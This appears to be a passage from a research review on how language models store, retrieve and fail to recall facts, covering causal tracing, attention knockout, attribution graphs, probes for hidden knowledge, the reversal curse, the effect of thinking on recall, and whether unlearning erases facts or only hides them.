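| They are sufficient, given the rest of the model | Put them into a model that lacks the fact | The second model may produce different keys |
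| They are editable | Change them and see whether the answer changes | The change may outweigh a fact held elsewhere |
| The fact is readable from them | Decode it from the weights or from what they add to the activations | The model may not use it, or an earlier layer may have supplied it |

Weights can be necessary for answering a question without holding the fact. The general selector that Ravfogel and colleagues found in their small transformers is a clear example. The model could not answer any question without it, but it still worked after the researchers replaced every fact.

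Garcia and colleagues came closer to showing sufficiency. They replaced the MLP of a small transformer with one built from an altered list of facts, and the transformer almost always gave the new answers, with hardly any side effects. When they changed 10% of the facts, scores for the best earlier editing methods fell as low as about 30%. The new MLP supplied the facts only because they had built it to fit the keys that the transformer's attention produced.

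A similar transplant could test a claim about the Oasis fact in a full-sized model. Researchers could take a model that does not know where the band first played, fine-tune a copy on the answer, and move the changed weights into the original one layer at a time. If a single layer were enough to make the original name the Boardwalk, however the question was worded, they could reasonably say that layer holds the fact. If it took the changes from ten layers together, they could not locate the fact more narrowly than those ten. Either result would apply only to a fact learned by fine-tuning, and pretraining may distribute facts differently.

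## Retrieval: how a stored fact reaches the output

Suppose a model is completing the prompt "Oasis played its first gig at the". It computes its prediction from the activations at the last token, "the", but the band's name comes at the beginning. The model could carry the name to the end of the prompt and look up the venue there, or it could look up the venue at the name's position and carry the venue to the end. Knowing which weights hold the fact would not tell us which of these happens.

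### The three-stage account

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found evidence that much of the looking up happens at the name. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model could complete correctly. Later researchers usually describe the process in three stages, which for the Oasis prompt would be:

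1. **Combination:** If the model splits "Oasis" into the tokens "O" and "asis", early attention layers bring information from the first piece to the second, so that the activations at "asis" stand for the band.
2. **Enrichment:** Early MLP layers add facts about the band at that position, perhaps its home city, its singer and its first venue.
3. **Extraction:** The words "first gig at" reach the last token, and attention then picks out the venue from everything at "asis".

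The second stage has to add many facts because tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens. At "asis", the model has not yet processed "first gig", so it cannot yet determine which fact the prompt requires.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues decoded a layer's activations at the subject's last token as if that layer were the model's final one, and listed the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They measured the share of listed words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share was close to 50% in the upper layers, compared with an average of 19% for the best of a subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

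The evidence for combination is less direct. The last token of a name is the only one that can receive information from all the others, and related words build up there far more than at the first token.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. In the Oasis prompt, information from "first gig at" would therefore reach the last token before information about the band.

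They also examined what each attention layer added at the last token. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one layer's addition favoured the model's eventual answer over every other token. That share fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words favoured at the subject's last token, so attention was not simply copying the strongest item. Extraction also depended on enrichment, becoming up to 50% less frequent when the researchers gave attention the subject's activations from an early layer instead.

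About a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention, so the account does not cover every fact. Attention weights may also hold part of some facts. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and in 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions the weights of some head themselves linked a token of the subject to the answer. Such a head could supply "Boardwalk" on finding only "Oasis". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-based models, but that in Qwen-based models the associations are concentrated more in attention.

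### How a wide window can mislead

Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, so that information could not easily pass through an adjacent layer instead. Causal tracing also often restores several layers at once. A window of layers can look important even when no single layer in it has much effect.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) encountered this problem in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They studied LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Restoring ten adjacent layers at a time produced two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25, as if the model retrieved the fact twice. When they tested single layers, the second peak broke up into many small contributions. They concluded that the ten-layer window had added these together and made them look like a second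 retrieval site.

Restoring the outputs of all the MLP layers in one peak was a better test than the single-layer one, because no MLP layer in the early peak had much effect alone either. This recovered 92% of the lost probability for the early peak and 21% for the late one. Restoring the early layers completely did almost nothing while the late layers stayed corrupted. The late layers therefore seem mainly to carry forward a fact that the early ones have already retrieved.

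### Minimal computation paths

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the layers that have to process a name before the model can answer. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German". They used two forms of patching.

The first, *lock*, copies the activations at the name after a given layer into the same position in all later layers. If the model still answers "German", it did not need to process the name further. The path ends at the earliest layer where this works.

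The second, *isolate*, tests which layers before that point are needed. The researchers run the model on a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then pass Merkel's embedding through only a chosen set of layers, feeding each layer's output into the next. At the skipped layers, they insert the activations for Gates, so anything that later tokens pick up there is about Gates instead of Merkel.

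A search combines the two operations, starting from the embedding and skipping as many layers as it can without losing the answer. In the paper's illustration, *lock* shows that processing up to layer 9 is enough. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and from there the search can jump to layer 8. The resulting path is minimal in that every layer on it is needed, although a different path might be shorter. To look for an alternative, the researchers repeat the search and let the path end at any depth.

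They applied this to 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The path lengths below include the embedding as one step.

| | LLaMA, first path | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Paths where later tokens need information from a layer along the way | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |
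| Wrong answers after replacing the path's final activations with another entity's | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Wrong answers when later layers get the path's final activations but earlier ones get another entity's | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |

Both models usually finished the necessary processing of the name early. Most facts needed several layers, but these were not always consecutive. At least one layer was skipped in 33.1% of LLaMA's first paths and 78.6% of Qwen's. The search found a different second path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

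The last two rows of the table show that the activations at the end of a path are necessary but often insufficient. Later tokens sometimes need information from layers along the path. Conflicting information about the other entity can't explain all the failures. When Hochman and colleagues copied the final activations of the first path into every layer, which removed all trace of the other entity, LLaMA still gave the wrong answer 37% of the time and Qwen 63%.

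The researchers could also build hybrids by joining the beginning of a fact's first path to the end of its alternative. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of LLaMA's prompts and 32.8% of Qwen's. Sometimes one layer on either path seemed to do what several layers did on the other.

Suppose a model can retrieve the Boardwalk through either of two paths, one using layers 2, 4 and 5 and the other using layers 7, 11 and 14. It can then lose any one of these layers and still reach the answer, so none of them is *the* place of retrieval. Each path also needs several layers, so no layer retrieves the answer alone even within one path.

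Two limits make the results weaker evidence about storage. Hochman and colleagues count any two non-identical paths as alternatives, so some pairs may share a crucial layer. They also changed activations only at the name, so attention heads at later positions could still have supplied part of the fact. A layer can be necessary because it puts the name into a form that another layer can use. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against retrieval in one step, but they do not show that every layer on a path holds a piece of the fact.

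It is also unclear whether the models use the alternative paths in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues say these may be leftovers from training that work only when someone intervenes. Earlier researchers had similarly found backup components that take over when the usual ones fail.

The number of steps seems more reliable than their exact location. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the name's own most recent activations instead of another entity's, the average path lengths barely changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

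The paper suggests why causal tracing does not predict where edits such as ROME's will work. If a fact has to pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. One could test this hypothesis by editing many facts and checking whether the edits work better at layers on each fact's path than at layers the path skips.

### Facts that depend on a date

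Many questions have different answers for different years. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. A model that completes "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has to select among clubs that are each correct for some year.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied such prompts in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It included only cases where the model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers. Attention knockout showed that information about the year moves to the name's tokens in the early and middle layers, and directly to the last token from the middle layers onward.

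To test how the year in a prompt affects the activations at "Ronaldo", the researchers copied those activations from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another. This raised the score of the first year's club, lowered the score of the second year's and left the other clubs' scores almost unchanged. Adding a general "2010" signal estimated from other subjects produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the activations carried more than a general signal for the year.

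The relation, here "played for", then affects which attention heads read from the name. Niwa and colleagues selected the heads whose attention to the name changed most with the relation, and removed what those heads carried from the name to the last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% when they did the same for randomly chosen heads that made similar contributions.

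The direct route works differently. The researchers took the signal that the last token receives from one year and added it to a prompt about another year. This recovered 37 to 49% of the difference in scores between the two answers, but at most 1% when they held the MLP outputs at the last token fixed. Attention therefore brings the year to the end of the prompt, but MLP layers there have to turn it into a preference for a club.

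To see how the routes combine, the researchers let only the name read the year, then only the last token, then both. In three models, the separate effects added up to within 5% of the combined effect. In the fourth, they fell 7% short of it. The two routes together accounted for 69 to 90% of the year's total effect. Both contributed on most prompts, in proportions that depended on the question. The route through the name contributed 64 to 75% for political and other positions, but only 20 to 46% for sports teams.

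These results require a change to the three-stage account. Earlier words can narrow the set of facts collected at the name, so attention does not always choose from a fixed set. MLP layers at the last token can also help select the answer. But Niwa and colleagues used only English prompts that begin with the year. If the year came after the name, it could not affect the answer through the name, because a token can't attend to later tokens.

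### Attribution graphs

The methods so far test positions, layers or heads that researchers chose in advance. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exploratory method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLP layers, built from 30 million features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words for capitals.

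An attribution graph shows which features were active on a given prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. Where the substitute fails to match the original model, the researchers add an error node to make up the difference. Because the graph describes the substitute, they test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin or first inferred that Dallas is in Texas, and the graph contained both a direct route and one through features for Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt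 about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step that was in neither the prompt nor the output. *ADAG* (2026) later found a related group of components in Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of "Austin" was 52.7% after an intervention on the group labelled "Dallas Texas", compared with 94% or more after similar interventions on several other groups.

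The second case concerns whether the model tries to answer at all. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and replied that it could not find a record of him. The graph suggested that a set of "can't answer" features is on by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

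This arrangement can fail because a model can recognise a name without having stored the answer to a question about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For the same reason, a model trained on a great deal of text about Oasis might invent a venue for the band's first gig if it has not stored the real one.

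The explanation is probably incomplete, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Turning on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

Attribution graphs leave much of the computation unexplained even when they are useful. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original had completed correctly but without great confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest substitute had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

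Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from features, with more weight given to nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that travels along paths with no error nodes. If features supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, only about 51% of the influence passes through features all the way.

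One of Ameisen and colleagues' sample graphs had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A newer method, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), averaged 0.902 and 0.617. Even with the newer method, about 38% of the influence between the prompt and the answer passed through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret. Researchers also usually simplify the graphs before reading them, which removes more information.

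The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why attention selected the source token. These scores don't reflect that gap, which matters particularly for retrieval because selecting the token is a large part of extraction in the three-stage account.

### Looked up or worked out

A model can work out the answer "Austin" from two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or look it up through a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, a model can recall Oasis's first venue or infer it from other facts.

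*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes two operations that resemble these. In feature combination, many inputs jointly produce one output, as when a network detects a circle from several edges. In feature recall, one input retrieves associations stored in the weights. An idealised MLP layer might use both for a simple look-up, first combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the basketball player, then using that feature to recall "plays basketball".

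The arithmetic does not separate them. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, one can read the result as each output combining all the inputs, or as each input bringing out its own list of associations. Both readings give exactly the same numbers. Beckmann therefore considers two possibilities. The distinction may only be a useful way of interpreting a network, or some measurable property of the weights may show which reading fits. The proposed measure, for each output feature, is:

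connectivity ratio = largest incoming weight ÷ sum of all incoming weights, ignoring minus signs

If "Boardwalk" receives a weight of 0.9 from "Oasis" and 0.05 from each of two other features, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. If it receives 0.3 from "Manchester", 0.3 from "club", 0.2 from "new band" and 0.2 from "first gig", the ratio is 0.3, which suggests combination. Beckmann proposes measuring many features to see whether the ratios form two separate clusters, which would make the distinction between recall and combination fairly sharp.

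But the ratio classifies single steps, and an answer usually takes several. Suppose an earlier layer has combined "Manchester", "club" and "new band" into one feature. The step from that feature to "Boardwalk" could have a ratio close to 1 and count as recall, even though the model inferred the venue. Conversely, inferring Austin from Dallas relies on recalling which state Dallas is in. Whether a model looked up an answer depends on whether it used a link to that particular fact or reached the answer through other facts.

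Interventions can test this more directly. If a model names the Boardwalk, researchers could replace its features for Manchester with features for Liverpool, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. If the model then named a Liverpool club, its answer would have depended on the city. If it still named the Boardwalk, it would more likely have used a direct link from the band, provided the swap had removed its representation of Manchester.

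The result could also fall between the two. If replacing Manchester lowered the probability of the Boardwalk from 0.9 to 0.5, the answer would depend partly on the city and partly on something else. Claude's graph for Dallas contained both a shortcut and a two-step route. For Michael Jordan, both features specific to the player and a general tendency to name a sport after the word "sport" favoured "basketball". Looking up and working out are clearly different kinds of route through the model, but a single answer can depend on both.

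## Stored facts that a model does not produce

If a model has stored the Oasis fact but can't retrieve it for a particular question, its wrong answer looks just like that of a model that never learned the fact. Two overlapping teams at Google Research and the Technion have tried to measure how often models fail to produce facts they have stored. Both gave the models information that an ordinary question does not include. One team supplied the correct answer and read the model's activations, and the other supplied the passage that normally comes before the answer.

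### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collect plausible answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and calculate:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A model can have several values of K for the same question, depending on how one scores the answers. The table shows three ways of scoring six answers to the question of who makes the Volvo B58.

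| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model generates it | Probability that the model judges it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
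| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. In the first column of scores, "Volvo" outscores every wrong answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so three pairs are ranked correctly. In the second, "Volvo Buses" outscores three wrong answers (its tie with "BMW Group" does not count) and "Volvo" outscores two, for a total of five. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gave "Volvo Buses" a slightly less than even chance of being correct. An answer can therefore contribute to a perfect K by outscoring these particular wrong answers, even if the probe does not classify it as true.

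Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the activations. Asking the model to judge an answer is an external method, because the score is the probability of the token for "correct". A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance could explain.

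They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone had married, who made a product, which record label represented a musician or who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, which another language model graded. The probe beat all three external methods they tried, for every model and every type of question. On average its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, a relative increase equivalent to going from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

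Prompting the model to judge each answer was always the best external method. The models could often recognise correct answers that they were unlikely to generate, and Llama's skill at this largely explains its small gap.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the sampled ones. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

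Sampling more answers and choosing the best is therefore of limited use. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, this method would have been right 32.0% of the time.

### What the probe may have added

The external methods involved no training, but the researchers trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions, so it might have learned some of the facts from those questions. They removed any training question that also appeared in the test, so the probe can't have learned from its training who makes the B58. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the number of training questions made little difference, as one would expect if the probe had learned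 a general signal of correctness rather than a list of facts.

The researchers trained the probe on wrong answers that the model had generated, because with invented ones the probe could have learned to detect answers to which the model assigned low probability. They also used only questions whose answers the model probably knew, since otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model was familiar with the subject. Comparing answers to the same question further reduces this risk, because general uncertainty about a question should affect all its candidate answers.

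The probe could still have used cues in the wording. For example, it might have learned that products often share a name with their manufacturer, which would favour both Volvo answers even if the model had stored nothing about the B58. A classifier given only the text, like Garg's baseline, would show how much such cues contribute. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models answered freely, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness on new tasks at least as well as probes did.

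Villuri and colleagues also ran an experiment with much tighter controls. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises in the prompt. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on the model's activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model always scored "yes" higher, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Raising the threshold for "yes" therefore increased accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any access to the activations.

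In the 8-billion-weight version of the model, the probe scored 0.989 and the difference between "yes" and "no" scored 0.980. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is convincing for their logic task but less so for facts. A badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with the model's own judgement of each answer and still found a gap in models of about the same size. The results may differ because the logic task puts all the necessary information in the prompt, whereas a model has to recall a fact such as who makes the B58.

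Another way to test a probe is to compare facts that appear in a model's training text with facts that can't appear there. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For rare facts, the probe scored 84%, but the model expressed only 54% of them in its answers. The gap was smaller in larger versions of the model. The two percentages are hard to compare directly because a probe that guessed would score about 50%.

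For the largest version, with 32 billion weights, probes scored 71% and 78% on two sets of questions drawn from the training text, but only 51% on two sets about events after the model's release. A probe that relied on wording alone should have done about equally well on both kinds of question. However, Ye and colleagues had kept only those newer questions that the models consistently got wrong. When they put five worked examples in the prompt, the probe's score on one of the newer sets rose to 70%. Wording may therefore explain part of what such probes detect.

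### Completing a passage and answering a question

Outsiders cannot read the activations of most commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues designed a test that uses only the models' answers. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model *encodes* a fact, they show it the passage that leads up to the answer. In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question added at the end. To count as *knowing* the fact, the model must pass the four questions described earlier, two in each direction, without seeing the passage.

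The model attempts each task eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either task with the passage, because one success is meant to show that the information is there.

Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models they tested.

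| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

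Leading models of 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking.

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models recalled a greater share of the facts they had encoded, though recall remained poor. Recall failures fell from about 91% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 41% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. As a share of all facts, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The smallest model had fewer recall failures by this measure because it had encoded very few facts that it could fail to recall.

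The strict definition of knowing also affects how many facts count as lost. A model has a recall failure if it always names the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis but never names Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40 to 50% of the facts they did not know by this definition, so they could still recall those facts in one direction.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

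Most errors that leading models make about rare facts seem to be failures to recall facts they have stored, although researchers have usually taken such errors to mean that the facts were not stored. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. The smaller Gemma models encoded a much smaller share of the rare facts than of the popular ones.

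Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when asked what B is, a failure they called the reversal curse. One explanation is that models learn by predicting the next token. If "Oasis" always comes before "the Boardwalk" in the training text, training makes "the Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis" but never directly rewards the model for producing "Oasis" after "the Boardwalk". Other researchers attribute the failure to the course of training, or to one of the two names appearing much more often than the other.

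The reversal curse was still present in the newer models, though it was much weaker than its name suggests. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. They infer that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

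That inference is too strong, because a multiple-choice question lets the model work forwards. Suppose the question is which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, and one option is Oasis. The model can retrieve facts about the band at the position of "Oasis" in the prompt, find the Boardwalk among them and match it with the question. This requires only a link from the band to the club. The result shows that the model has stored the fact in a form that can help with reversed questions, but it might still have no link from the club to the band.

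### Whether completing a passage shows storage

A model that completes a passage about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" may have worked out the answer from the rest of the passage. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by switching thinking off and excluding answers that seemed easy to guess. But a model can infer something without writing out its reasoning. Claude, for instance, got from Dallas to Austin through Texas without writing any intermediate steps.

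The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages did not contain simple cues that would let a model with a basic command of English infer the answer. A larger model might infer more because it knows more related facts. One could test this with passages that are as informative as the originals but describe recent events the model can't have seen in training. Its success rate would show how often inference alone is enough.

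Conversely, a model might complete the passage because it has memorised the text, without having stored the fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this with biographies of invented people. When each person had a single biography, a model could memorise the text and still be unable to answer questions about that person, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. The model could answer when the training text described each person several times, with varied wording and sentence order.

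After varied training, probes could read a person's details from the activations at the name. Without varied training, the details depended more on the other words in the biography. In terms of the key-value memory described earlier, this suggested that the model in that case had stored the birthday under a key made from the whole passage, so the name alone did not match the key.

In Calderon and colleagues' test, such a model would count as encoding the fact but failing to recall it. They compare facts like this to lost keys, and facts the model never encoded to empty shelves. But here the model fails because of how training stored the fact, so asking in a better way might not help. Storage and access are hard to separate in this case, as Newell's slogan that representation is knowledge plus access suggests.

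### Why thinking brings out more facts

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not know without thinking. For facts that were not encoded, the paper gives the rate as 5 to 15% in one place and 5 to 20% in another. This difference suggests that thinking mainly helps models recall what they have stored, though a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

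Thinking helped most with the kinds of questions on which recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a gap of 2 points between the two types.

In the models trained to think, thinking also raised the share of questions that a model got right nearly every time. More varied answers could raise the chance that at least one of eight is right, but they cannot explain this gain in consistency. The Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step, got at least one answer right more often but became less consistent.

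In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for how thinking helps. The first is that thinking gives the model more computation before it answers. To isolate this effect, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on an easier set. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain came partly from the length of the text, not only from the switch to thinking mode. On the difficult questions, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

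The filler contains no facts, so whatever the model needed for the additional correct answers must already have been in its weights, either as the answers themselves or as facts from which it could infer them.

The other explanation is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. With thinking switched off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but succeeded when given a list of the first nine. This example is not purely about recall, since the list also saves the model from having to count. But across the whole test, questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning did not clearly benefit more than simple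 ones.

Related facts help only if they are right. On the difficult questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact the model mentioned was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

*Thinking to Recall* also counted how many questions a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Thinking raised this number for all three models tested, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* suggests that the right reasoning for recall is whatever retrieves the memory, even if it is not deductive or makes no sense to people.

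### Comparing the two measurements

Calderon and colleagues interpret the result in *Inside-Out* differently. Facts that seem accessible only by reading the activations may be ones the model would produce in the right context. The 1,000 sampled answers to the Volvo question all came from the same prompt, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do with another one. Adding a Wikipedia passage about Volvo's buses to the prompt might have been enough for the model to produce the correct answer.

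This is plausible, and both sets of results fit it. Context also helped the probe in *Inside-Out*, which read the model's activations after the researchers had added a candidate answer to the prompt. When that answer was "Volvo Buses", the model could retrieve facts about the company and compare them with the question. The probe therefore measured something closer to recognition than to recall, much as a multiple-choice question does.

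"Context" has to mean more than wording, though, because Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests comparing formal questions with more natural versions. The direction of the question, the presence of the passage and the chance to think did make a difference. A direct test of their interpretation would take the 9% of questions where the probe ranked first an answer that the model never gave, and supply a relevant passage or let the model think. If the model then produced the answer, the fact was not hidden in any deep sense. If it still failed, the probe would have found something harder to reach from outside the model.

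The two numbers cannot be combined or compared directly. The 40% is a relative difference in ranking for three fairly small models, while the 95 to 98% is the share of Wikipedia facts that much stronger models could complete in context. Each method can also overestimate what a model has stored, the first if the probe uses cues in the wording and the second if the model infers the answer from the passage. Since the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is reasonably good evidence that models store facts they do not produce when asked a plain question, but much weaker evidence of how many.

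### Unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model, such as a private detail about someone who appears in the training text. Unlearning is further training intended to do this while leaving the model's other information intact. A simple method reverses ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted answer less probable. If the model then stops giving the answer, the information may be gone, or the model may still store it but have learned not to express it.

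Unlearning could train some components to suppress "the Boardwalk" while leaving intact those that favour it, just as an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in the 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They used common unlearning methods to make the models fail at questions about celebrities, which Llama had originally answered correctly 92% of the time. They then estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. The neuron supports the answer if the product is positive and suppresses it if the product is negative.

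If unlearning had erased the facts, the supporting influence should have fallen. With most methods, it fell much less than the suppressing influence grew. In Llama, after one widely used method, the new suppression appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens attend to which others. The training seems to have interfered with retrieving the facts more than it erased them. However, these influences were estimated, not measured by switching neurons off one by one.

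A second measurement supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues decoded Llama's intermediate layers as if each were the last and checked whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. If the model had no information about the answer, this would happen about half the time. After unlearning with the same method, it happened only about 20% of the time in some of the later layers, so the model must still contain information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. They also designed a method that penalises new suppression during unlearning. With it, the supporting influence fell across all layers, and the correct answer scored higher close to 50% of the time.

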